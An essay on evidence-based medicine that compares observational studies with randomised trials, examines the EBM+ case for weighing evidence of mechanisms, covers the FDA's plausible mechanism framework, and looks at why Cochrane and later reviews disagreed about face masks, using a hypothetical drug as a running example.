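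A study that starts after women have begun taking a drug can make a harmful drug look protective. To illustrate with exaggerated numbers, suppose 10,000 women start a drug, another 10,000 don't, and 100 in each group are prone to heart attacks. Without the drug, a fifth of the prone women who are still well have an attack each year, so 20 have one in the first year and 16 in the second. With the drug, 60 have an attack in the first year. The risk then returns to normal, and 8 of the remaining 40 have one in the second year. Over the two years, there are 68 attacks among women on the drug and 36 among the others. A study that began in the second year would count only 8 and 16, so the drug would appear to halve the risk.

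Most of the women in the trial were also long past the menopause, whereas the nurses had typically started hormones close to it. In 2008 Miguel Hernán, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and his colleagues reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study as a series of emulated trials, each comparing women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The nurses' results then looked much like the trial's, with signs of a raised risk in the first two years and little effect overall. The estimates were imprecise, and researchers still dispute whether women who start early gain any protection.

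Defenders of the hierarchy can fairly cite this case as support, because a panel that rated the original studies low would have been right. Critics can answer that the nurses' data were sound and the analysis was at fault. But Hernán's team knew the trial's result before they began, so although their work shows that the conflict can be explained, it doesn't show that anyone would have got the right answer in 1995.

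### What the averages hide

One famous failure can't tell us how often observational studies mislead. Toews, Anglemyer and colleagues (2024), in *Healthcare outcomes assessed with observational study designs*, updated a Cochrane review of that question. They found 47 reviews that had set trials beside observational studies of the same treatments, and combined 34 of them, covering 2,138 trials and 2,785 observational studies. Their measure is a ratio of ratios:

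ratio of ratios = relative risk in the trials / relative risk in the observational studies

A value of 1 means perfect agreement. For outcomes that patients want to avoid, such as death, the review found a value of 1.08 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.15). If observational studies put a treatment's relative risk at 0.70, trials would on average put it at 0.76. The 2014 version of the review also found 1.08. The value was 1.12 for medicines alone, and 1.00 for observational studies that used propensity scores, though with an interval from 0.86 to 1.17.

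We can learn little about any one question from this average, because errors in opposite directions cancel, so it is a weaker objection to GRADE's two-level gap than it looks. If one observational study doubles the true relative risk and another halves it, their average error on this scale is zero, though both are badly wrong. Toews and colleagues also give a prediction interval of 0.81 to 1.44, the range in which the next such comparison would probably fall. If we apply that interval to the relative risk of 0.70 from the zelvarin health records, a trial might find anything from 0.57, a large benefit, to 1.01, no benefit. Even this range is probably too narrow for a single drug, since many of the reviews had already averaged over several treatments.

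Other figures support this. Toews and colleagues could compare the direction of the effect in 28 reviews, and in 10 of them the trials and the observational studies probably found effects in opposite directions. All 28 pairs of confidence intervals overlapped, but wide intervals overlap easily. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an overview of reviews of medicines, found no significant difference on average. However, 43% of its pairs of estimates differed by an extreme amount, and 18% differed significantly and had opposite signs.

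Toews and colleagues used GRADE to rate the certainty of their own result as low, taking off one level for bias in the reviews and one for inconsistency.

Nutrition is a useful test because trials of diet are hard to run and much advice rests on cohort studies. Toews and colleagues report a comparison by Schwingshackl and colleagues of 97 pairs of results on diet and disease, which found a ratio of ratios of 1.09 (1.04 to 1.14). The gap was smaller when both kinds of study looked at a similar intake. A trial may give people vitamin pills while a cohort study records what they eat, and there is no reason to expect the same effect from both. Some of the disagreement in this literature therefore comes from differences in what was studied, not from error.

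### RCT-DUPLICATE

RCT-DUPLICATE, a project partly funded by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), tried to compare observational studies with randomised trials on the same questions. Researchers at Harvard emulated 32 trials of medicines using three American insurance databases. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. The researchers chose trials that seemed possible to emulate because the insurance claims recorded the drugs, the outcome and the main confounders. They used propensity scores to try to balance the groups on more than 100 patient characteristics, and registered each protocol before comparing outcomes.

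Afterwards the researchers classed 16 of the emulations as close and 16 as loose. In a close emulation, the database captured the comparison drug and the outcome reasonably well, and the trial had none of four features that are hard to emulate: treatment that began in hospital, a run-in period that kept only patients who did well on one of the drugs, a forced stop to patients' existing medicine, and a delayed effect.

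| Measure of agreement | All | Close | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database results | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion on statistical significance, at least in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference no larger than chance would explain | 75% | 88% | 69% |

One of the worst disagreements between a trial and a database analysis involved IMPACT, a trial of three-drug inhalers for chronic lung disease. The ratio was 0.85 in the trial, in favour of the three drugs, and 1.13 in the database analysis, against them. Both results were statistically significant. Patients in IMPACT had to give up their usual inhalers on entry, and many had already been on three drugs, so some of those in the two-drug group had just lost a medicine that was working. Patients in ordinary care seldom give up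 a working medicine in this way. It is debatable which result doctors should use.

The attempt to reproduce SAVOR-TIMI, a trial that compared a newer diabetes drug with placebo, failed in a more familiar way. Claims data contain no placebo group, so the team compared people starting the new drug with people starting a much cheaper, older class of drug. The new drug appeared to cut heart attacks, strokes and related deaths by 35% before adjustment and by 19% after it, with a narrow confidence interval of 14% to 24%. The trial found no effect. Wang and Schneeweiss had expected bias, because wealthier patients tend to get the expensive drug and claims barely record wealth. The study still passed its bias check, which used a control outcome for which the team already knew the right answer.

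When a trial and an observational study disagree, the trial may sometimes be the one in error. EINSTEIN-PE and EINSTEIN-DVT tested the same anticoagulant, the first for clots in the lungs and the second for clots in the legs. The lung trial found a hazard ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.67 in the database study. The leg trial found 0.68, compared with 0.75. Both trials had wide confidence intervals, so chance in the lung trial could explain the mismatch.

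There are two reasons to be careful with the strong results in the column for close emulations. Dropping one or two outlying pairs could move the correlation for the whole set anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86. Wang and Schneeweiss also devised the split between close and loose emulations after they had met the difficulties it describes. The *Concordance* review, by an unrelated team under a different Wang, offers a partial check. It applied the same criteria to 106 emulations from 49 studies, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for close emulations. The database estimate fell inside the trial's interval in 79% of close pairs and, by subtraction, 55% of loose ones.

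The pattern holds in a weaker form. It is less clear whether the listed design differences account for most of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues used such differences to predict the size of the disagreement, their model explained only about a tenth of the variation. The rest could be due to chance, hidden confounding, or differences that nobody had listed.

### Forecasts

Nearly all of these comparisons have the same weakness as the hormone reanalysis, because the researchers could look up the trial results. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hemkens and colleagues, which examined observational results published before the matching trials. Those results exaggerated the benefit, with a ratio of ratios for deaths of 1.31 across 16 comparisons.

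Predictions made before a trial's results are known are therefore better evidence than reproductions of known results. Wang and Schneeweiss (2026), in *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative*, presented predictions for seven ongoing trials, six of which have since reported. Four of the six predictions fell inside the trial's confidence interval. The most accurate was for SOUL, which tested semaglutide tablets in people with type 2 diabetes at high risk of heart disease. The prediction was 0.85 and the trial result was 0.86. The unadjusted database figure was 0.54, so adjustment removed a great deal of confounding and brought the estimate close to the trial result, which it had failed to do for SAVOR-TIMI.

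Another of the four successes is weak evidence, because the PRONOUNCE trial in prostate cancer ended early with an interval so wide, from 0.59 to 2.79, that almost any forecast would have fallen inside it. Both failed predictions underestimated the benefit of treatment. The team predicted no difference in a diabetes trial called GRADE, which found a 21% reduction. They also predicted that one anticoagulant would cut bleeding by a third compared with another, but it more than halved the odds. Six trials are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they are the fairest test so far.

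### What regulators accept

US drug regulations allow comparisons without randomisation, but usually reserve comparisons with past patients for special circumstances. Their examples are diseases with high and predictable mortality, and drugs whose effect is self-evident, such as general anaesthetics. This is close to the reasoning behind GRADE's large-effect rule. *Real-World Data and Real-World Evidence in Regulatory Decision Making*, which summarises a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, describes growing use of health records to supply a comparison group when everyone in a trial gets the new drug. This is done mainly for serious and rare diseases where randomising patients is impractical or unethical.

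At the webinar, Wang and Schneeweiss proposed a more ambitious approach for drugs that already have one successful trial and now need evidence for a new use. Researchers would first emulate the existing trial in a database and measure how far the result differs from the trial's. They would then study the new use with the same data and methods, and correct the result by that difference, scaled for the size of the studies. The FDA funded the webinar, but Wang and Schneeweiss spoke for themselves and not for the agency.

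The correction assumes that the error is about the same for both uses, which Wang and Schneeweiss say can't be tested. In their demonstration, they emulated a trial of injected semaglutide to calibrate a study of the tablets. The scaled error was +0.10 with one way of using the propensity scores and −0.12 with another, so the correction would have moved the estimate in opposite directions. Both errors were small, and the team handles the uncertainty by trying a range of corrections, but in a close case the choice could still change the conclusion.

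### When a lower starting level is earned

The comparisons support GRADE's defenders more than the average of 1.08 suggests. Based on the prediction interval from Toews and colleagues, an observational relative risk has to be below about 0.69 (1 divided by 1.44) before the matching trials would probably show any benefit. The interval probably understates the error for a single drug, so GRADE's stricter cutoff of 0.5 for a large effect looks about right, and less arbitrary than its critics think.

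A low starting level of certainty is clearly justified when a study compares users with non-users, or an expensive drug with a cheap one, because hidden differences between the patients are likely. It is also justified when follow-up doesn't begin with treatment, as in the original hormone studies, and when the data record the outcome or the main confounders badly. In the loose emulations, only about half of the estimates fell inside the trial's confidence interval, which fits GRADE's definition of low certainty, that the true effect may be substantially different from the estimate.

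Downgrading the evidence by two levels seems too much for a registered emulation that compares new users of two similar drugs, in data that capture the outcome. Around 80% to 90% of close emulations gave estimates inside the trial's confidence interval, and GRADE defines moderate certainty as "probably close to the true effect". These were favourable cases, though, because the RCT-DUPLICATE team picked trials that suited their data. Of the 541 papers that Wang and colleagues excluded after reading them in full, 446 emulated hypothetical trials, so their results could not be checked against a real one. Doctors would most like to rely on studies of this kind, but their accuracy is unknown.

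A reward based only on the label "observational" would score the SOUL forecast and the old hormone studies alike. In the Cochrane Handbook chapter *Including non-randomized studies on intervention effects* (2024), Reeves, Deeks and colleagues tell reviewers to look at specific features of a study's design instead of its label. A rubric could likewise include questions about when follow-up began, who the comparison patients were and what the records left out.

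## What does EBM+ add, and how reliable is evidence of mechanisms?

Questions about follow-up and comparison patients would help a rater judge zelvarin's health records, but they give the laboratory finding no role. In 2017 a group of philosophers, scientists and doctors formed the EBM+ consortium to give such findings an official role. They want reviewers to search for and appraise evidence of mechanisms as openly as they do clinical studies. Their programme is based on a thesis about causes that the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson published in 2007.

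### The Russo-Williamson thesis

According to Russo and Williamson, anyone who wants to establish that A causes B in medicine normally has to establish two claims:

- A and B are appropriately correlated.
- Some mechanism explains instances of B in terms of A and can account for the correlation.

"Appropriately" means that A and B are still correlated after researchers adjust for other factors that could link them. "Can account for" means that the mechanism's effect must be big enough to explain the size of the correlation. For example, a mechanism that operates in one patient in a hundred can't explain how a drug halves admissions.

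The thesis concerns what has to be established. *Evidential Pluralism*, an introductory web page from the University of Kent, calls this object pluralism and distinguishes it from study pluralism, which says that reviewers should scrutinise both clinical studies and studies of the mechanism, where these exist.

A sceptic can accept object pluralism and still see little use for laboratory papers. If twenty good trials found that zelvarin halves admissions, and neither chance nor bias could explain the result, the trials would have established that a mechanism exists, even if nobody knew what it was. In *The EBM+ movement*, Wilde (2023) gives this answer to the objection that doctors have rightly accepted many treatments on clinical studies alone. The answer defends object pluralism, but it also limits what EBM+ can add, because it implies that studies of mechanisms matter most when the trials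 are few, small, flawed or in conflict.

In *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, a chapter of the EBM+ handbook, Parkkinen et al. (2018) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. Their example is atorvastatin, which blocks an enzyme that the body needs to make cholesterol. A mechanistic study provides evidence about a step in a mechanism. Whether a study counts as mechanistic depends on the question, so a randomised trial showing that a drug lowers cholesterol is mechanistic if the question is about heart attacks. Parkkinen et al. add that mechanistic studies don't normally justify a treatment on their own, and that a mechanism without evidence is only a "just-so story".

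### The procedure, applied to zelvarin

EBM+ reviewers first appraise the clinical studies, much as EBM reviewers do. If those studies settle the question, they stop there. If not, they write down a specific hypothesis about each link in the mechanism. For zelvarin, the hypothesis might be that the drug blocks the hormone in patients as it does in the laboratory, that the kidneys then release salt and water, and that patients who carry less fluid stay out of hospital.

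The reviewers turn each link into a question and search the literature. This is harder than searching for trials because studies of mechanisms come in many forms and databases index them poorly. For each finding, they ask how well scientists understand the method behind it, whether independent methods give the same result, how closely the cells or animals resemble patients, and whether the effect holds under different conditions. They also look for mechanisms that would work against the drug, such as a second hormone that takes over from the one zelvarin blocks.

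The reviewers then rate the quality of the evidence on GRADE's four levels. They use the 2004 definitions, which depend on how likely further research is to change their confidence. GRADE's developers later dropped that wording, partly because some research will never take place. The EBM+ handbook keeps it and applies it to any research that is possible in principle. Finally, the reviewers combine quality and confidence into a status for each claim.

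| Status of a claim | Standard |
|---|---|
| Established | High-quality evidence justifies high confidence |
| Provisionally established | Moderate-quality evidence justifies high confidence |
| Arguably true | Evidence of at least moderate quality favours the claim clearly, or low-quality evidence justifies high confidence |
| Speculative | The claim fits none of the other levels |
| Arguably false, provisionally ruled out, ruled out | The same three standards, applied to the denial of the claim |

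A simple rule produces the verdict on the treatment:

status of "A causes B" = the lower of the status of the correlation and the status of the mechanism

For zelvarin, doctors have good evidence that excess fluid puts heart failure patients in hospital. But nobody has shown that the drug blocks the hormone in patients, or that the body doesn't compensate. The evidence for the correlation comes from a small trial and from health records that may be misleading. The mechanism and the correlation both look speculative, so the verdict is speculative too. Under EBM+, the laboratory finding counts, but only as support for one link in the mechanism. A careful EBM+ reviewer would therefore reject the moderate certainty rating in the answer that weighs mechanisms, just as a GRADE rater would.

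The last step is to judge whether a trial's result applies to other patients. A drug that worked in a trial will probably work in them too if the same mechanism operates and nothing stronger counteracts it. Wilde gives the example of benoxaprofen, a painkiller that worked in its trials but not in an older population.

### Where the verdicts differ from GRADE's

Wilde suggests that the treatment of chronic hepatitis C may be a case where evidence of a mechanism strengthens the verdict. Chemists attached polyethylene glycol to interferon, an antiviral drug, to make it last longer in the blood. Trials found better results with the modified drug, but flaws in those trials could have produced the difference. Independent evidence about the antiviral mechanism helped rule this out. EBM+ counts the benefit as established because both the correlation and the mechanism are established. A GRADE rater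 with the same worry about the trials would take off a level for risk of bias, leaving moderate certainty, and would have no rule for restoring that level.

The practical difference may be small, since a panel can recommend a treatment on moderate certainty. Williamson (2020), in *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*, notes that the UK's guideline body recommended the modified drug and cited only clinical studies. He thinks those studies alone were not enough and that the panel may have relied on the mechanism without recording it.

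Homeopathy shows the opposite effect. Wilde cites a meta-analysis of randomised trials in which patients did better on homeopathic remedies than on placebo. Many of these remedies are so dilute that they probably contain none of the original substance, and nobody has established how they could work. Under the EBM+ rule, the benefit is therefore not established either, and reviewers who consider the mechanism ruled out must consider the benefit ruled out too. But conflict with chemistry is not on GRADE's list of reasons to lower a rating, so if the trials were clean and consistent, raters could not mark the evidence down for it.

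The EBM+ rule of taking the lower status is generous. Suppose causation amounts to correlation plus mechanism, with probabilities p and q. The probability that both hold lies between p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of p and q. If p and q are both 0.9, it lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and the rule in effect gives 0.9. This is reasonable if the two claims tend to be true or false together, as they often will, since the mechanism has to be one that can account for the correlation.

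The same approach is riskier within a mechanism. EBM+ reviewers treat a mechanism as being as well established as its weakest link, but a long mechanism can be doubtful even when every link is well supported. If a mechanism has five independent links, each 90% certain, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

### What a trial can detect

Mechanisms also affect how a trial should be read, and the standard example is folic acid. Spina bifida and similar defects arise when the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, fails to close. It closes by about the 28th day of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. The UK Medical Research Council therefore tested folic acid taken from before conception until the twelfth week, in women who had already had an affected pregnancy. The results, published in 1991, showed 6 affected pregnancies among about 600 with folic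 acid and 21 among about 600 without it, a reduction of roughly 70%.

Greenhalgh (2026), in *Adding a '+' to 'EBM' Is Insufficient and Misleading*, imagines the same trial, except that women start folic acid at their first antenatal visit. The neural tube has closed by then, so the trial would have found no effect however many women it enrolled. A rater who checked the randomisation, blinding and missing data would find no fault. With enough women, the confidence interval would be narrow and the evidence could keep its high rating.

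The imaginary trial gives the right answer about folic acid taken late, but it would be a mistake to apply that answer to folic acid in general. A GRADE rater could lower the evidence rating by one level for indirectness, but would have to know when the neural tube closes to see that a few weeks' delay matters.

In less extreme cases, poor timing hides part of an effect. Steroids given before a premature birth take about a day to mature the baby's lungs, and the benefit fades after about a week. Suppose, using invented numbers, that steroids halve a 20% risk of breathing trouble in babies born within that window and do nothing for the rest. If 40% of treated babies are born within the window, the average risk among treated babies is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%. An analyst who records only whether the mother ever received steroids will find that they cut the risk by a fifth instead of a half.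 Greenhalgh notes that a risk-of-bias assessment would miss this problem.

### What a measurement means

Knowledge of mechanisms also shapes what researchers measure. Vitamin D deficiency looks like a simple laboratory result, but Greenhalgh describes four decisions behind the number, drawing on a 2026 paper by the philosophers Phyllis Illari and Federica Russo:

- **Which form to measure.** Laboratories measure a storage form, because the active form is unstable and can rise as the vitamin runs short.
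- **What level counts as deficient.** Experts still disagree.
- **Whether to count only the vitamin that is available to the body.** Much of it is attached to a protein whose own level varies.
- **Which laboratory test to use.** The differences between tests didn't matter when doctors cared only about bones, but they may matter for cancer or heart disease.

A measurement that suits one treatment can be useless for another. Trials of ways to stop smoking often confirm that people have quit by testing for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. Someone who has quit smoking but still uses nicotine patches will test positive, so trials of patches have to measure carbon monoxide in the breath instead.

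Most large trials of vitamin D supplements have found no general benefit. Greenhalgh reports Bouillon and colleagues' suggestion that this may be because most participants already had enough vitamin D. Trials in such people would be unlikely to show a benefit if the vitamin helps only below some threshold, but they should show one if more is better at every level.

A believer in any failed treatment can invent a mechanism to explain away its trial results. The folic acid case is stronger because embryologists already knew, before the trial began, when the neural tube closes. The threshold idea about vitamin D is respectable only as a prediction that people with a real deficiency will benefit, which a trial in such people could disprove.

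### CAST and the case against mechanisms

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher of medicine, has collected treatments that doctors adopted because of a plausible mechanism and that clinical studies later found useless or harmful. They include bloodletting and the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which doctors gave because they feared that babies on their backs would choke on vomit. Observational studies showed that front sleeping was more dangerous, and by one estimate the advice led to tens of thousands of deaths.

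Drugs for irregular heartbeats show how reasoning from mechanisms can fail. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this idea. The researchers first identified patients whose extra beats were suppressed by the drugs, then assigned them to continue on encainide or flecainide or to take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results in 1991. The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4, with 63 of the 755 patients on them dying over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

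The researchers had confirmed one link of the mechanism in every patient, and the treatment still killed people. Howick argues that this happens because knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete. A drug can set off processes that nobody anticipated, and a convincing account of the known ones discourages people from looking for others. He also argues that evidence of mechanisms is unnecessary where good trials exist, but he would accept mechanistic reasoning as evidence where reviewers can overcome these problems.

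Defenders of EBM+ reply that nobody had appraised the evidence for the mechanism. According to Parkkinen et al., there was little reason to think that fewer extra heartbeats would mean fewer deaths, and a proper review might have stopped the drugs from being recommended. They concede that this is clearer in retrospect. Their argument has the same weakness as the reanalysis of the hormone studies, because it explains a failure that was already known.

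The rule of taking the lower status gives EBM+ a better defence. Before CAST, doctors lacked good trials of whether the drugs prevented deaths, so both the correlation between taking the drugs and surviving and the claim that the drugs worked were speculative. But EBM+ sometimes lets an established mechanism support the correlation as well, and a drug company could have argued that suppressing extra beats was such a mechanism. Reviewers would have had to insist that the last link, from fewer extra beats to longer life, was still untested, which many doctors failed to recognise at the time.

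Predictions from better-supported mechanisms can also fail. Dalcetrapib raises HDL, or "good" cholesterol, and Parkkinen et al. accept that there was arguably good evidence this would protect the heart. A randomised trial found no clear effect on heart disease. Researchers then identified one genetic group that seemed to benefit and another that seemed to be harmed, and in 2018 Parkkinen et al. considered the resulting conclusion credible. A later trial in about 6,000 patients from the group that had seemed to benefit found a modest reduction in heart problems that chance could explain. The genetic explanation may still be right, but it has been harder to confirm than it first seemed.

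### Regulators and drug companies

Philosophers Dennis Sung and Bennett Holman argued in 2023 against using evidential pluralism, the philosophy behind EBM+, in drug regulation. Their example is aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021 largely because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although its two main trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed mental decline. Its maker has since abandoned it. Two later antibodies that also clear plaques slowed decline modestly in large trials, so the mechanism may be partly right, but the FDA still approved aducanumab before there was enough evidence that it slowed decline.

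A strict EBM+ review would probably not have called aducanumab's benefit established, because the trials left the correlation in doubt. Sung and Holman's example is therefore stronger as a warning about how EBM+ could work in practice than as a refutation of its procedure. Once regulators accept mechanisms as evidence, companies can offer an impressive one when their trials disappoint. Holman has also criticised EBM+ as "friction-free", meaning that it describes how to reason from evidence but neglects the companies that pay for much of it.

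Other critics doubt that medicine needs EBM+. Mohammad Hassan Murad and Samer Saadi wrote in the title of a 2022 article that EBM "has already adapted". Their view has some support, because GRADE raters already use knowledge of mechanisms to judge indirectness and confounding. EBM's founders also wrote in 1992 that doctors need to understand how diseases work to interpret studies. Wilde answers that EBM offers detailed guidance on finding and appraising clinical studies but little on doing the same for evidence of mechanisms. Readers therefore can't check how a panel used this evidence, even if the panel used it well.

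### Feasibility and malleability

Williamson addresses the worry that nobody has time to review the laboratory literature on every treatment. He admits that there are very few systematic reviews of a treatment's mechanisms. One team reviewed possible mechanisms for melatonin but never combined its findings with those from the clinical studies. His main example, from a different field, is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which decides whether chemicals and other exposures cause cancer.

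IARC assesses studies of people, animals and mechanisms separately, then combines the assessments using a fixed table. For example, as Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, limited evidence in people counts as proof that a substance causes cancer in humans if there is also sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence of a mechanism. IARC has completed more than a thousand evaluations, so the approach is feasible.

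Reviewing evidence of mechanisms also takes many people and a lot of time. For a 2018 evaluation of styrene and two other chemicals, IARC needed subgroups with 35 members in total, 15 of them for mechanisms. They spent about a year preparing, met for eight days and took more than another year to publish. EBM+ would take less work, since reviewers turn to mechanisms only when the clinical studies are inconclusive. But IARC has a standard list of ten characteristics that carcinogens tend to have. Reviewers of treatments have no equivalent, so reviewers of zelvarin would have to work out their own list of what to look for.

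Another worry is malleability, meaning that reviewers with different interests can reach different verdicts from the same evidence. Jacob Stegenga makes this criticism of EBM itself, and EBM+ would seem more vulnerable to it because it involves more judgements. Williamson replies that additional evidence usually narrows the range of reasonable conclusions, especially when it is of a different kind. Laboratory studies have different flaws from trials and often come from teams with different interests. The two kinds of evidence also make up for each other's weaknesses, since a trial can show the net effect of a complicated mechanism and a mechanism can show whether a correlation is likely to be causal.

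This works to the extent that the errors are independent. Suppose a doctor gives a drug even odds of working, and a trial and a laboratory study each favour it by 4 to 1. If their errors are independent, the odds become 16 to 1. If both errors come from the same mistaken assumption, for example that fewer extra heartbeats mean fewer deaths, the second study may add almost nothing. Williamson's evidence that reviewers agree in practice is also thin. He reports "anecdotally" that IARC's assessors differ little over mechanisms, and cites one drug reaction for which EBM+ and a rival method gave similar verdicts. He acknowledges that malleability needs more testing.

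### The reply on motivated reasoning

Jones and colleagues, who include Williamson, extend this defence to motivated reasoning, in which people look for evidence that supports what they already want to believe. They call it a category error to rank mechanistic studies as more biased than trials, because mechanistic studies have no single design. Some are randomised trials, and others are animal experiments, computer models or interviews. Reviewers can check each study with a tool made for its design. Such tools exist for laboratory studies, but Jones and colleagues accept that simulations of interacting people or cells may need a new one.

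They also argue that reviewers who must consider every relevant study have less opportunity to cherry-pick. This seems right if the search is complete, but when the literature is scattered, reviewers can cherry-pick through how they search. IARC addresses this by publishing an open call for studies, declaring its experts' interests and letting outsiders observe the meetings. Those safeguards are part of how IARC is organised, so a small team following the EBM+ handbook would have to adopt them deliberately.

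They also argue that EBM+ sets a higher standard. It requires confidence that further research won't overturn the finding, whereas, they claim, the orthodox approach calls a treatment effective whenever the confidence interval excludes zero. That may be true of some trial reports, but it is unfair to GRADE, in which a result can get a low rating because of bias or inconsistency even when its interval excludes zero.

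A critic could accept most of this and still prefer simple rules. Jones and colleagues cite Andreoletti and Teira, who point out that a rule such as "approve after two positive trials" is harder to manipulate than a standard that requires judgement. IARC's table moves EBM+ towards rules, but experts still have to decide what counts as strong evidence of a mechanism before they can use the table. The team's worked example on face-mask mandates, which the next section examines, shows how much depends on such decisions.

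### The dispute inside EBM+

The most recent challenge comes from people who sympathise with EBM+. In the paper that describes the vitamin D decisions, Illari and Russo argue that reviewers can't appraise correlations and mechanisms separately and combine them afterwards, because every study of a correlation already depends on assumptions about mechanisms. Greenhalgh supports them in a commentary dated November 2026, and concludes that the plus sign is misleading because it suggests that mechanisms are added once the correlation has been appraised.

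The disagreement is among close colleagues. Illari and Russo helped build EBM+ with Williamson, and Greenhalgh works with him on a research project. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), who included Illari, Russo and Williamson, had already written that evidence of mechanisms is often needed to set up and evaluate randomised trials. The new claim is that this undermines the order of the EBM+ procedure.

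Her objection is a strong one against the procedure as Williamson presents it. Reviewers first ask whether the clinical studies are enough to establish or rule out an effect, and consider mechanisms only if they aren't. Suppose reviewers had several large, well-conducted versions of the imaginary folic acid trial, none of which found an effect. They could conclude that folic acid doesn't work without ever asking when the neural tube closes. Defenders could point out that the handbook also contains a tool for extracting assumptions about mechanisms from clinical studies. Using it at the start of every review would answer much of the objection, but the two kinds of evidence would no longer be neatly separated.

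Illari and Russo propose tables that show red flags, for example where studies have measured different things under the same name. The tables contain no scores, and experts decide whether a flag marks a defect or a sensible choice. This makes the tables useful to a panel but hard to turn into a reward, much like the overall impressions that GRADE's developers ask raters to respect.

EBM has elaborate tools for weighing correlations, but Greenhalgh concedes that "nothing comparable exists for mechanism". Illari and Russo's tables record whether the literature supports a proposed mechanism, but they can't be used to choose between two accounts that look equally plausible. Greenhalgh warns that a framework that requires evidence of mechanisms without a way to weigh it may lend authority to whichever account is most readily available.

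Greenhalgh is asking how to weigh a whole explanation against its rivals. The existing bias tools, which Jones and colleagues might cite in reply, cover many kinds of mechanistic study but assess one study at a time. The EBM+ handbook offers questions and ratings for whole mechanisms, but when it appeared in 2018, its tools were test versions that only the EBM+ team had tried out. Nobody seems to have collected many early ratings of mechanisms and compared them with what later trials found, as Toews and colleagues did for observational studies. Howick's list of failures can't replace such a comparison because it doesn't show how many plausible mechanisms turned out to be right.

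### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

The FDA has proposed a formal role for evidence of mechanisms where ordinary trials are impossible. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby who had a life-threatening enzyme deficiency with a gene-editing therapy designed for his mutation. No one could have run a large trial, because hardly anyone else has the same mutation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) traces the agency's proposal to an article that FDA officials published that November in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

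The FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (February 2026) is draft guidance, marked as non-binding and "not for implementation". It covers therapies tailored to specific genetic conditions with a known biological cause. Its stated purpose is to help developers produce enough clinical data to show that a therapy is safe and effective, so a plausible mechanism doesn't replace evidence from patients. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* notes that people often call the framework a pathway, but the FDA says it does not create a new route to approval. Developers must still meet the existing legal standards.

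According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), developers have to identify a specific genetic, cellular or molecular abnormality clearly connected to the disease, and the therapy has to act directly on the cause. AGG's *New Frontier* lists further evidence that may support approval, including biological markers, proof that the therapy reached its target, and comparison with the disease's natural history (its usual course without the therapy).

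These conditions address several of Howick's objections. The mechanism has few links, so fewer can fail. Two independent links that are each 95% certain will both hold about 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the five-link mechanism above. Doctors can check in the patient whether the therapy reached its target. When the untreated disease follows a predictable course, a clear improvement also provides the correlation that the Russo-Williamson thesis requires. The framework can still lead to errors, because uncommon harms can't be detected in a few patients, and a comparison with past patients is misleading if ordinary care has improved since.

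The same reasoning would give little support to zelvarin, because heart failure has many causes, patients' outcomes without a new drug vary widely, and there are enough patients for a large randomised trial.

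## Why do the two approaches disagree about face masks?

In January 2023 Cochrane updated its review of physical ways to slow respiratory viruses, such as masks, handwashing and distancing. The review, by Tom Jefferson and colleagues, considered only randomised trials. A 2024 review also considered observational studies and evidence of mechanisms. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025) write in *Protocol* that Cochrane found the evidence on masks weak, conflicting and non-definitive, while the later review found it strong, consistent and definitive. Greenhalgh led the later review, so this summary isn't neutral, but the two reviews did reach different conclusions.

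### A cautious review and its reception

*Mechanisms Matter* (Ratnayake, 2026) reports that the Cochrane review included 19 trials of masks. Participants included hospital staff, students, and pilgrims on the Hajj. Some trials compared masks with no masks, others compared types of mask, and others combined masks with handwashing. Jefferson's team rated the certainty of the evidence low to moderate. They wrote that the pooled trials "did not show a clear reduction in respiratory viral infection" with medical masks. They also found no clear difference between medical masks and respirators, which fit more tightly, when health workers used them in routine care.

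Newspapers, many members of the public and one of the review's authors took this to mean that masks don't work, and Cochrane's editor-in-chief had to issue a clarifying statement. The wording didn't support that reading. The zelvarin trial didn't show a clear reduction in admissions either, but its results were compatible with a 46% cut. Greenhalgh and colleagues themselves call Cochrane's conclusions appropriately cautious for the trials it reviewed.

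The review quickly drew objections. Chughtai, in *Yes, masks reduce the risk of spreading COVID*, criticised its method and its assumptions about how viruses spread. Naked Capitalism's *Do Masks Work During the Pandemic?* (2023) publicised a preprint in which Yaneer Bar-Yam and colleagues alleged quantitative errors. By contrast, the sociologist Robert Dingwall, in *The Spectator*, read Cochrane's earlier reviews as suggesting little or no benefit. He also wrote that biases in separate trials are likely to cancel out when reviewers pool them. Biases can cancel out if they run in opposite directions, but if people in most trials leave their masks off, pooling the trials gives a more precise underestimate of the effect of wearing one.

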